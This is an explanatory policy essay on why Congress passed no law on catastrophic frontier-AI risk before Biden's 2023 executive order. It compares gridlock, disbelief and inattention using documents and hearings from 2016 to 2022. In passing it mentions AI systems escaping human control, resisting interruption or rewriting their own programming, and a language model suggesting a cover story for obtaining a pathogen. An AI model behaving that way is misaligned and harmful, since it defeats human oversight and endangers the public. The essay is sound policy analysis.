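# Congressional inaction and the US executive-branch route to frontier AI policy in 2023

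## The question, and how US laws and executive orders are made

Before 2023, no US federal statute or regulation required developers of advanced AI to guard against mass-scale harm from their systems or to tell the government about such dangers. The first such rule came on October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order, a written presidential directive to federal agencies. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies building the most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Congress considered many AI bills in 2023 but enacted none that imposed similar requirements.

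Several things could explain the delay. Congress may have been unable to pass measures that many of its members wanted. Officials may have judged the danger unreal or too remote to act on. Or the subject may never have come to their attention. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what happened in 2022 and 2023 and of how Congress and the president make rules.

### Frontier AI and the events of 2022–23

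Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year has usually fallen behind by the next. Catastrophic risk is the risk that such models lead to mass harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, enabling major cyberattacks, or escaping human control. Biden's order covered models that could pose all three kinds of danger. Much of the political debate about AI concerned other harms, such as discrimination, fraud, faked images and lost jobs. An AI bill on faked images, for example, is not evidence that its sponsor had catastrophic risk in mind.

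Public interest rose sharply after November 30, 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use. The company released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, on March 14, 2023. Later that month, an open letter called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Elon Musk, and by December it had nearly 34,000 signatures (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers.

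Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer then convened nine closed forums on AI, which ran from September to December 6. Biden signed the order while the forums were under way, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT.

### How a bill becomes law, and where it can stop

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill on any subject with almost no effort. To become law, the bill must then get through a series of veto points, stages at which a person or group can stop it.

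According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue in any detail. The chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks which ones get attention. The committee may hold a hearing on a bill, but the key step is the markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority in favor. Most bills that fail therefore do so without a vote, often with no reason in the public record.

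A bill that clears committee goes onto a calendar, and many go no further. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what reaches the floor, usually by one of two routes:

- Under "suspension of the rules", members debate for at most 40 minutes, offer no amendments, and need two-thirds of those voting to pass the bill.
- Under a "special rule", a simple majority is enough, but the Rules Committee must first write the terms of debate. The majority party holds nine of its thirteen seats and generally runs it on the leadership's behalf.

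Senate leaders have weaker tools. The majority leader can ask for unanimous consent to take up a bill, but any senator can object. If one does, the leader must move to proceed to the bill, and senators can debate both that motion and the bill itself without limit. No rule lets a simple majority end debate on legislation. Opponents can therefore filibuster a bill by prolonging debate, or threatening to, so that it never reaches a final vote.

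The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion to limit debate, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths agree (usually 60 senators), at most 30 more hours of consideration follow. The final vote then requires only a simple majority. A contested bill may need to go through this twice, once on the motion to proceed and once on the bill, so even a measure with 60 supporters has to compete for floor time. The threshold remains despite many calls for reform. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, but Greene (2026) reported in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that they will still need Republican votes to pass most legislation.

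The second chamber must then approve the same text, which it often does without changes. If it amends the bill, the two chambers trade versions or appoint a conference committee to negotiate one, and both must accept the result. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but seldom does. A bill that has not finished this process when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to start again.

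Sponsors can get around some of this. Senate rules mostly allow amendments on unrelated subjects, so a measure that would never get floor time alone can be added to a bill that Congress is bound to pass. Sponsors usually use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. But the few leaders who settle its final text can drop the addition.

The parties split control of the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress*, the House opened with 222 Republicans, 212 Democrats and one vacancy. The Senate had 49 Republicans, 48 Democrats and three independents who sided with the Democrats. A bill with the support of all 51 senators on the Democratic side still needed nine Republicans to overcome a filibuster. In the House, Republican leaders had to be willing to schedule it. If they brought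 it up under suspension of the rules and every Republican voted yes, at least 68 Democrats had to join them. Biden, a Democrat, was president throughout and was unlikely to veto an AI bill that the White House favored.

### What a president can do without a new statute

An executive order avoids all of these stages. However, it has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). The president's constitutional powers mostly concern the armed forces and foreign affairs, so few orders on domestic matters rest on them alone.

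The president can tell federal agencies what to study, what guidance to write and how to use the authority they already have. To put a duty on a private company, the president generally needs a statute. One such statute is the Defense Production Act, which Richards gives as an example of a delegated power. President Donald Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry processors operating during the COVID-19 pandemic. Without a statute, an order could not set up a licensing system for AI models or create a new ground for suing their developers. A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not provided, or to attach new conditions to money that it has. In 2018, a federal appeals court struck down a Trump order for attaching such conditions to money for cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement.

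Courts judge disputed orders using a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. President Harry Truman had ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unconstitutional. Under Jackson's framework, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. The middle category, which Jackson called a "zone of twilight", covers cases where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Truman's seizure fell into the weakest category because Congress had provided other methods of seizure that he had not used.

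Even an existing statute may not authorize what the president wants to do. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts thought it "telling" that no president had used the law that way before 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Roberts would also have applied the "major questions doctrine", under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for actions of great economic or political significance. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts, but a president who uses an old statute in a new way should still expect to face the argument.

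Orders are also easy to undo, because a later president can revoke one by signing another, without consulting Congress. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to post notices telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Orders are among the quickest ways for a new president to change policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, so a predecessor's orders are an obvious target. Congress can cancel an order that rests on a delegated power, or make it durable by writing it into law.

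### Three explanations and what each predicts

Legislative gridlock is the failure of Congress to pass a measure that is on its agenda and has substantial support. The political scientist Sarah Binder has measured something close to it. In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), she treated the issues discussed in the *New York Times*'s unsigned editorials as the national agenda for each Congress from 1947 to 2012, regardless of the paper's position on them. She then checked news coverage and congressional documents to see whether Congress and the president had acted on each issue, a method outlined in Brookings' *3 Charts that Capture the Rise in Congressional Gridlock*. Deadlock had risen steadily over half a century. In the latest count in *Polarized We Govern?*, 75 percent of salient issues, those with four or more editorials, ended in deadlock.

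With a failure rate that high, failure is the ordinary outcome for a bill on frontier AI, and on its own is little evidence of what members thought of the risk. Binder's count also leaves out issues that nobody raises, so an issue must get some attention before it can count as gridlocked. Her measure is looser than the definition above in one respect, since it includes issues on which most members may have been content to do nothing.

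Official disbelief means that officials have considered catastrophic AI risk and concluded that it is unreal or too remote to act on. Inattention means that they have not formed a considered view because the subject has not reached the agenda. Disbelief and inattention would leave different records.

| What to look at | If gridlock was the cause | If disbelief was the cause | If inattention was the cause |
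|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | Several on catastrophic risk, with sponsors from both parties, which stall at a veto point | Few, and colleagues object that the danger is imaginary or distant | Almost none |
| Laws passed on other AI matters | Few on anything contested; the rest are uncontroversial or travel on larger bills | Laws on the AI problems that officials take seriously | Laws on the AI subjects that did reach the agenda |
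| Powers the president already held | The president uses them, since Congress cannot block that route | The president knows of the risk and leaves them unused | Nobody proposes using them for this purpose |
| Officials' own words | Concern about the risk, and complaints about votes or procedure | Reasons for dismissing it | Silence |

Presidents' use of their existing powers is the hardest test of the claim that gridlock explains inaction, because a filibuster cannot stop a president from using a law already passed. If presidents had a usable statute for years and did nothing with it, gridlock cannot be the whole reason. They may still have had legitimate reasons to hold back. A president may doubt that an old law will hold up in court, or may prefer to wait for a new statute that the next president cannot revoke alone.

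A lack of bills is also evidence against gridlock as the explanation for congressional inaction, because introducing a bill is so easy. This evidence is weakened, though, because members with limited staff may not draft bills they expect a committee chair to ignore.

Disbelief and inattention are harder to separate from each other, because both lead to inaction and differ mainly in what officials said. Silence does little to distinguish them, because someone who finds an idea absurd may never mention it. Better evidence comes from cases where officials had to take a position, such as when a witness raised the risk at a hearing or staff had to decide whether to include it in a national strategy.

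Different explanations can also be true of different years, or of different people in the same year. A single committee chair who thinks the risk is science fiction can stop a bill that most members support. That is gridlock by the definitions above, even though the chair acted out of disbelief. Some officials may accept the risk but still oppose a rule because they fear losing ground to China or prefer voluntary commitments by companies, and none of the three explanations covers that position.

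## What federal officials said about catastrophic AI risk before 2023

White House officials took a written position on catastrophic AI risk in October 2016, and senators asked expert witnesses about it seven weeks later. In the main federal AI policy documents of the next six years, officials wrote far more about discrimination, privacy, competition with China and the cost of regulation than about catastrophic risk.

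### The Obama White House in 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a study of AI. The office co-hosted five public workshops, including one on safety and control, and received 161 written comments. On October 12 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the findings in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

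The paper distinguished narrow AI, which does a specific job such as translating text, from general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. It also described how general AI might go wrong. A sufficiently capable system might design a better one, which might do the same, until humans could no longer understand or control the machines. In the worst case, humans would go extinct.

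The council's Committee on Technology concluded that "concerns about super-intelligent General AI should have little impact on current policy." Its main argument was that, in the near to medium term, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. Work on the smaller problems, the committee argued, would build the capacity to deal with larger ones. The committee allowed that prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but did not want it to be the main driver of AI policy.

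The committee also agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that nobody would build general AI for at least decades. Researchers had made little headway by extending narrow systems, and their predictions had often been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that computers would outplay humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. In a cover letter, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans' broad intelligence in the next 20 years. According to a footnote, explosive growth in machine intelligence might not even be possible.

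The experts disagreed more than the word "consensus" suggests. Another footnote gave the range of forecasts for general AI as 2030 to centuries away, and cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought there was at least a 50 percent chance of it by 2040. The passage appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI.

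The argument that policy should be the same whether or not the danger was real was plausible in 2016. No company had a general-purpose model that could give much help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, so companies would have had little to report under a rule like the one in Biden's 2023 order. The argument gets weaker as models improve, because some rules are justified only if the danger is real. The committee limited its claim to the near and medium term, and the agencies on its AI subcommittee, which included the CIA and the National Security Agency, were supposed to watch for important milestones.

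Researchers at the workshops had suggested candidates for those milestones. One was a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Another was progress on transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one area to new ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 later fitted parts of this description, since each could write code, translate and answer questions on almost any subject.

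President Obama took much the same view in an interview with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for an issue of *Wired* that Obama guest-edited. The magazine published the interview on the same day as the report, according to MIT News. Obama said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, according to MIRI. He saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If it came at all, perhaps in three or five decades, he expected later generations to see it coming and "figure it out".

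Much of the advice the White House received was also skeptical. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, said that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence. He wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering, but not to curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". Tim Day of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" had no place in serious policy discussions.

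Other respondents were worried. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, recommended work on four technical problems, including how to build a system that does not resist human interruption. The worried respondents whom MIRI quoted mostly asked for research and long-term study, and did not propose to the White House that it regulate AI developers.

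Reactions to the report also differed. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had called for democratic control of AI development since 2002, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that officials' low estimate of AI's impact had led them to make weak recommendations on transparency. MIRI, whose staff were among the people most concerned about superintelligence, called the result "very promising" and praised officials for acknowledging the debate and recommending research on longer-term capabilities.

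### Hearings in Congress in 2016 and 2018

On November 30, 2016, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing on "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", which he described as the first congressional hearing on AI. His opening statement, included in full in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, was about economic growth, workplace changes, privacy and the danger of losing the lead to China or Russia. Cruz referred to "potential threats" from AI but did not mention loss of control.

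Half as a joke, Cruz later asked the witnesses, "Does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" according to Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials. Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Cruz also asked whether Elon Musk was right to worry that AI developers were "summoning the demon", according to the Computing Research Association's report *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016).

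The witnesses told him there was no imminent threat. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, said that nothing like Skynet was close to possible with current technology. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, compared existing systems to "idiot savants". But CRA reported that all of them agreed people should start thinking about the long-term dangers immediately. Horvitz wanted early work on questions such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

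Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than a year old. Brockman argued that working on questions people could already answer was more important, and would help with the longer-term ones. He thought the biggest risk was that AI research would lose its openness.

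Brockman's written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, was a little more urgent. He told senators that the field was already moving from narrow systems to general ones, meaning systems that could solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into problems. This is a less demanding standard than matching a person at everything. He noted that engineers had treated security as an afterthought when they built the internet, and urged the AI field to consider safety from the start. He recommended that the government monitor AI, forecast its progress and meet regularly with companies, so that OpenAI and its peers would know what to track on the government's behalf. He also asked for more funding for basic research.

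Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, addressed catastrophic AI risk in one sentence. In a section mostly about cars, surgical assistants and weapons, he mentioned fears that smart systems might modify themselves and listed them among the concerns that should guide research.

Brockman and Horvitz gave senators reasons to fund research and track progress, but they did not ask for binding safety duties on AI companies or offer any other rule to put in a bill. Cruz's colleagues also had other worries. Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* reported that Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, also brought up Musk, but only to repeat his prediction that robots would take many people's jobs.

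Two House subcommittees returned to general AI at a joint hearing on June 26, 2018 (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Members wanted to understand how general AI differed from narrow AI and what research was under way to develop it, according to IPWatchdog (2018), a website on patents and technology. Brockman testified again. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, pushed back on some of Brockman's assumptions. Persons said many people in the industry were mildly skeptical about how quickly general AI would appear, even with exponential growth in computing power, IPWatchdog reported. Well before 2023, then, members of both chambers had heard about general AI and been told by experts that it was probably not close.

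### Federal documents from 2020 to 2022

In November 2020, near the end of Trump's first term, White House budget director Russell Vought told federal agencies how to approach AI in the private sector. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), a memorandum also known as M-21-06, listed possible harms to privacy, civil liberties, public health, safety and security. Vought also asked agencies to consider discrimination and cyberattacks.

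Vought focused the guidance on narrow AI and excluded general AI, although the definition he cited from a 2018 statute was broad enough to include systems "designed to think or act like a human". He did not say whether general AI was possible or dangerous. The line between the two was already becoming hard to draw, because five months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many unrelated tasks.

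The memorandum also made new rules harder to justify. Agencies had to avoid "a precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard and put American leadership at risk. Vought told them they did not need to mitigate every foreseeable risk and should weigh a rule's expected benefits against its costs. Such a test can justify a rule against an unlikely disaster if the harm would be large enough, but an agency would have needed evidence about a kind of AI that Vought had left out of the memorandum's scope. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the scope reasonable but criticized the memorandum's treatment of risk.

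The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created in 2018, approved its final report on March 1, 2021. Its members viewed most of their findings in terms of competition with China, according to Inside Defense, a trade publication. The commission's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) had chapters on emerging threats, AI in warfare, autonomous weapons, and establishing justified confidence in AI systems.

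The commissioners considered mass harm, warning, for example, that an adversary could use AI to engineer a more lethal pathogen, a danger that Biden's order later covered. Their main concern was what hostile states and groups might do with AI, and they gave no chapter to the possibility of a general system escaping its developers' control. The report suggests that people in national security took some forms of catastrophic risk seriously when they could picture an enemy behind them, so it is poor evidence that officials dismissed such risk.

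In October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the Biden White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. It addressed problems such as unsafe or ineffective systems, algorithmic discrimination and misuse of personal data, but not human extinction or loss of control over AI. The Blueprint shows which AI problems the White House was raising publicly at the time. Because it was a civil rights document, its omission of those two risks is weak evidence of what White House officials believed about them.

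### Rejection, acknowledgement and silence

These statements fall into three groups: considered rejection, acknowledgement without action, and silence. Some fit only loosely.

| Date | Who | Position on catastrophic risk | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Possible, but should have little effect on current policy | Considered rejection as a basis for policy |
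| October 2016 | President Obama | Distant; watch for warning signs | Considered rejection as a near-term priority |
| November 2016 | Cruz's subcommittee | Cruz asked about it; witnesses advised research | Acknowledgement without action |
| June 2018 | House science subcommittees | Members heard doubts that general AI was close | Acknowledgement without action |
| November 2020 | Vought | Left general AI out of the guidance | Silence |
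| March 2021 | National Security Commission | Warned about weapons and pathogens; no chapter on loss of control | Partial acknowledgement |
| October 2022 | Authors of the Blueprint | Wrote about civil rights and ordinary safety | Silence |

The 2016 report is the clearest case of official disbelief, but the council thought the danger remote, not imaginary, and expected the government to keep checking. Vought and the Blueprint neither repeated nor disputed the council's reasoning. Their silence fits inattention at least as well as disbelief. None of the reasons the council or Obama gave in 2016 involved votes in Congress.

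Officials may have been more worried in private than in public. Many agencies have to approve a document like the 2016 report, which encourages cautious wording, and an official who warned about killer machines risked sounding like a science fiction fan. Some people in government did take extinction seriously. Jason Matheny, a member of the National Security Commission, had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction, and he went to work in the Biden White House in 2021.

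There is some evidence against the objection in Obama's case. He said in the *Wired* interview that he had spoken to people such as Musk who feared superintelligent machines, so he had heard the argument from its advocates. By his own account, he still told his national security team to concentrate on nearer threats. He may have left things out when describing a private instruction in public. But he was speaking informally, without a dozen agencies to satisfy, and his tone was no more alarmed than the report's.

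If officials were privately worried about catastrophic AI risk, that would also do little to support gridlock as an explanation, because Congress was not stopping them from looking for ways to use the president's existing powers.

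## AI laws and orders the US adopted before 2023

Between 2017 and 2022 Congress backed AI research, created federal AI offices and ordered a study of threats to human civilization. President Trump signed two executive orders on AI, and the Biden administration restricted sales of AI chips to China. None of these measures required American developers to guard against catastrophic risk. They show which AI subjects could get through Congress and how much a president could do without it.

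### Research and voluntary standards

Trump's February 2019 executive order launched the American AI Initiative, a plan to promote AI research and coordinate the agencies working on it. His December 2020 order set principles for the government's own use of AI. Both orders instructed federal agencies and put no duties on companies.

Congress soon wrote a similar program into law. On March 12, 2020, Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, introduced the stand-alone bill, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), with two other Democrats and three Republicans. House Science Committee Democrats wrote in a short summary, *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, that the bill was meant to ensure that the United States "leads the world" in trustworthy AI.

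Congress passed a version of the bill as part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2021, which Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI. He wanted Congress to repeal a law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and he objected to renaming military bases that honored Confederate officers. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The AI program became law on January 1, 2021, less than ten months after Johnson introduced the House bill.

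As of mid-2025 it was arguably the most expansive AI law that Congress had passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set up:

- an office in the White House to support the initiative, and a committee of agencies to write a strategic plan;
- an advisory committee of outside experts;
- a network of research institutes, and a 12-member task force to plan shared computing and data for researchers;
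- new work for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

Congress authorized about $391 million over five years for NIST's part, though it still had to appropriate the money separately. NIST published the framework in January 2023, and companies could ignore it without penalty. According to AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), an entry in a database of AI laws, the act as a whole applies mainly to the government.

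The risks in the act are mostly ones that officials were already discussing publicly: bias, threats to privacy and security, lost jobs, and uncertainty about who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. NIST could also study the safety and "control" of AI systems and how well they withstand deliberate attacks. Those topics also matter for catastrophic risk, but Congress listed them alongside data management and documentation as elements of trustworthy AI.

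General AI appears once in the advisory committee's duties. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) requires the committee to advise the president on the state of AI science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". Greg Brockman had recommended similar monitoring to senators in 2016. Congress had therefore accepted that general AI was worth tracking, but it did not say what should happen if the committee reported that general AI was near. It listed safety as a separate item in the committee's duties.

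The act's definition of AI has proved durable. Trump adopted it in his January 2025 order on AI, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces.

Congress returned to voluntary standards in the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed on August 9, 2022. The act mainly subsidized American chip manufacturing, at a cost of about $52 billion including related research. A short section on NIST covers nonbinding guidelines for "safe and trustworthy" AI systems. According to Counsel Stack, Congress had in mind qualities such as accuracy, explainability, privacy and reliability. These qualities describe a product that works as intended.

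### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

The law that came closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk was the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), though it was not presented as an AI law. Four senators introduced it on June 23, 2022: Republicans Rob Portman of Ohio and John Cornyn of Texas, and Democrats Gary Peters of Michigan and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire. Peters chaired the homeland security committee, which handled the bill, and Portman was the committee's senior Republican. A House version followed on July 28 with one cosponsor from each party, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) record *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

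The Senate committee approved the bill on August 3, as Congress Docket's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) shows, but the full Senate never voted on it separately. In October, an amendment under Portman's name proposed adding the text to the annual defense bill, according to the Congressional Record (2022). This was a good vehicle because Congress was about to agree on a defense bill for the 62nd year in a row, as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2023 National Defense Authorization Act* shows. Biden signed the defense bill on December 23, exactly six months after the senators introduced their bill.

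The final law kept the bill's main idea but gave the work to less senior officials and toned down some of the language. The enacted wording is in Title 6 of the U.S. Code.

| | Senate committee's version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The president, with a new interagency committee | The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
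| Global catastrophic risk | Risk of events that would significantly harm, set back or destroy human civilization worldwide | Risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide |
| Existential risk | Potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction | Unchanged |
| Technological threats | Intentional or accidental threats from "emerging technologies" | Unchanged |
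| Timing | Report within one year, then every ten years | Unchanged |

Officials had to describe catastrophic scenarios, including very unlikely ones, and estimate their likelihood and consequences where they reasonably could. They also had to explain what limited their knowledge and say whether the risk would rise or fall over the next decade. Other provisions required plans for looking after civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test those plans.

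The law's examples of catastrophic threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. AI is not on the list, although the same defense law included the Advancing American AI Act, which instructs agencies about their AI programs. *Overview, Recent Advances, and Considerations for the 118th Congress* (2023), by Laurie Harris of the Congressional Research Service, lists that act among recent AI laws. The senators may have thought of AI as one emerging technology among several, or wanted a phrase that would also cover engineered viruses and technologies not yet invented. Either way, members could vote for the law without deciding whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

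A law that orders a study is weaker evidence of concern than one that imposes duties. A study costs little, and this law required only some federal officials to do anything differently, so AI companies had little reason to lobby against it. A senator who thought that machines taking over was a fantasy could support the study because of pandemics, or in the hope that it would show the fear was unfounded. Companies usually resist laws that impose costs on their industry, so when Congress passes one, it shows that enough members thought the danger justified a fight.

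Still, the act suggests that Congress did not find all talk of human extinction ridiculous. Six years after Ted Cruz's joke about Skynet, senior senators from both parties had put a definition of existential risk into federal law. The act also shows that a bill on catastrophic risk could avoid gridlock if it required little and had the right sponsors, but not whether a bill that imposed real costs on AI developers could have avoided it too.

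### What the RAND assessment concluded about AI

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research center that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, runs for the department. They asked for a focus on six threats, this time including AI. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered "emerging technologies" by examining AI and synthetic biology. RAND announced the results in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on October 31, 2024, ten months after the department's own report to Congress was due.

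The researchers reviewed published, unclassified work and concluded that AI mainly amplifies other dangers. For example, a faulty warning system might convince a leader that a nuclear attack was under way. Drug-discovery software could design toxic molecules instead, and one study had found that a language model would suggest a cover story for acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Willis and colleagues added that attackers would still need equipment and skill, as well as information, to make a weapon.

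They were much more skeptical about AI taking over. They found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen in the next 30 years, and thought its likelihood over a century was unknowable. They wrote that even if people lost control of a highly capable system, it was unclear how it would then cause a catastrophe. They described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

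This was a judgment about the evidence, which they rated as poor in both directions. They could estimate that an asteroid impact large enough to devastate the whole planet happens about once every 10 million years. For AI, they had little data and few rigorous models, so they called the risk "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts could not agree on how to model it or what probabilities to use. They turned to surveys instead. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. In another study, a group of 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

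A 5 percent chance by 2050, which falls within the 30 years, does not obviously fit with the absence of compelling evidence. Presumably Willis and colleagues did not find expert opinion compelling. They did include a pause in AI development among the possible ways to reduce the risk. They also found that AI was the only one of the six threats for which planning a response and recovery made no sense, because nobody knew what form the disaster would take.

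The assessment is of limited use for explaining what officials did before 2023. It came out a year after Biden's order, and its findings do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion. It is best read as a record of what careful outsiders told the government in 2024, which was that misuse of AI could make several existing dangers worse, while takeover remained speculative. AI has improved a great deal since then. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, also described AI as worsening existing risks, including cyberattacks and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but treated this as already happening as systems became more capable.

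### How many AI bills Congress considered

Harris found that members of the 117th Congress (2021–2022) introduced at least 75 bills that focused on AI or had AI provisions, and that only six became law.

The Congressional Research Service reported that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since January 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those laws were AI provisions in defense or spending bills. The total does not separate the 115th Congress (2017–18) from the 116th (2019–20), and it includes more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

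Congress used defense and spending bills to pass AI provisions, as one would expect under gridlock, but most of those passed before 2023 were of a kind that few people oppose, such as research funding and advice to agencies. Some members had tried to go further. Harris described earlier bills that would have required companies to assess and report on the effects of automated decision systems in areas such as health care, hiring and criminal justice. Congress did not enact any such broad rules. These proposals addressed unfair or mistaken decisions about individuals, so their failure shows that regulating AI companies was difficult even when the harm was familiar and already happening.

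These figures don't show whether anyone introduced a bill aimed at catastrophic AI risk before 2023. The most relevant data are in *From Proposals to Enactment*, by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin. The paper sorts 150 AI bills from Congress's website by subject, with a category for general AI. Three of the 150 had passed, none of them on AI safety. However, the paper's totals cover 2017 to August 2025, so they combine years with few AI bills and years with many. The collection is also incomplete, because Harris counted half that number of bills in the 117th Congress alone. It could easily be missing a minor bill on catastrophic AI risk.

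If there was no such bill, or only one or two that nobody noticed, gridlock is a poor explanation for the lack of a law in those years. Confirming that there was none would require searching the text of every AI bill from 2017 to 2022, including those whose titles do not mention AI, such as the 2022 catastrophic-risk act.

### The October 2022 chip export controls

The executive branch also acted on its own authority, which a count of bills does not include. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules requiring a license to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The bureau planned to refuse most applications.

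The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on processing power and on the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training, exceeded both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data slowly enough to comply with the rules.

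The bureau relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it did not need a new law. Congress had passed the act as part of that year's defense bill, and it lets the executive restrict exports for national security reasons. Agencies normally ask for public comments before making a rule, but the bureau did not have to. The main restrictions took effect within two weeks.

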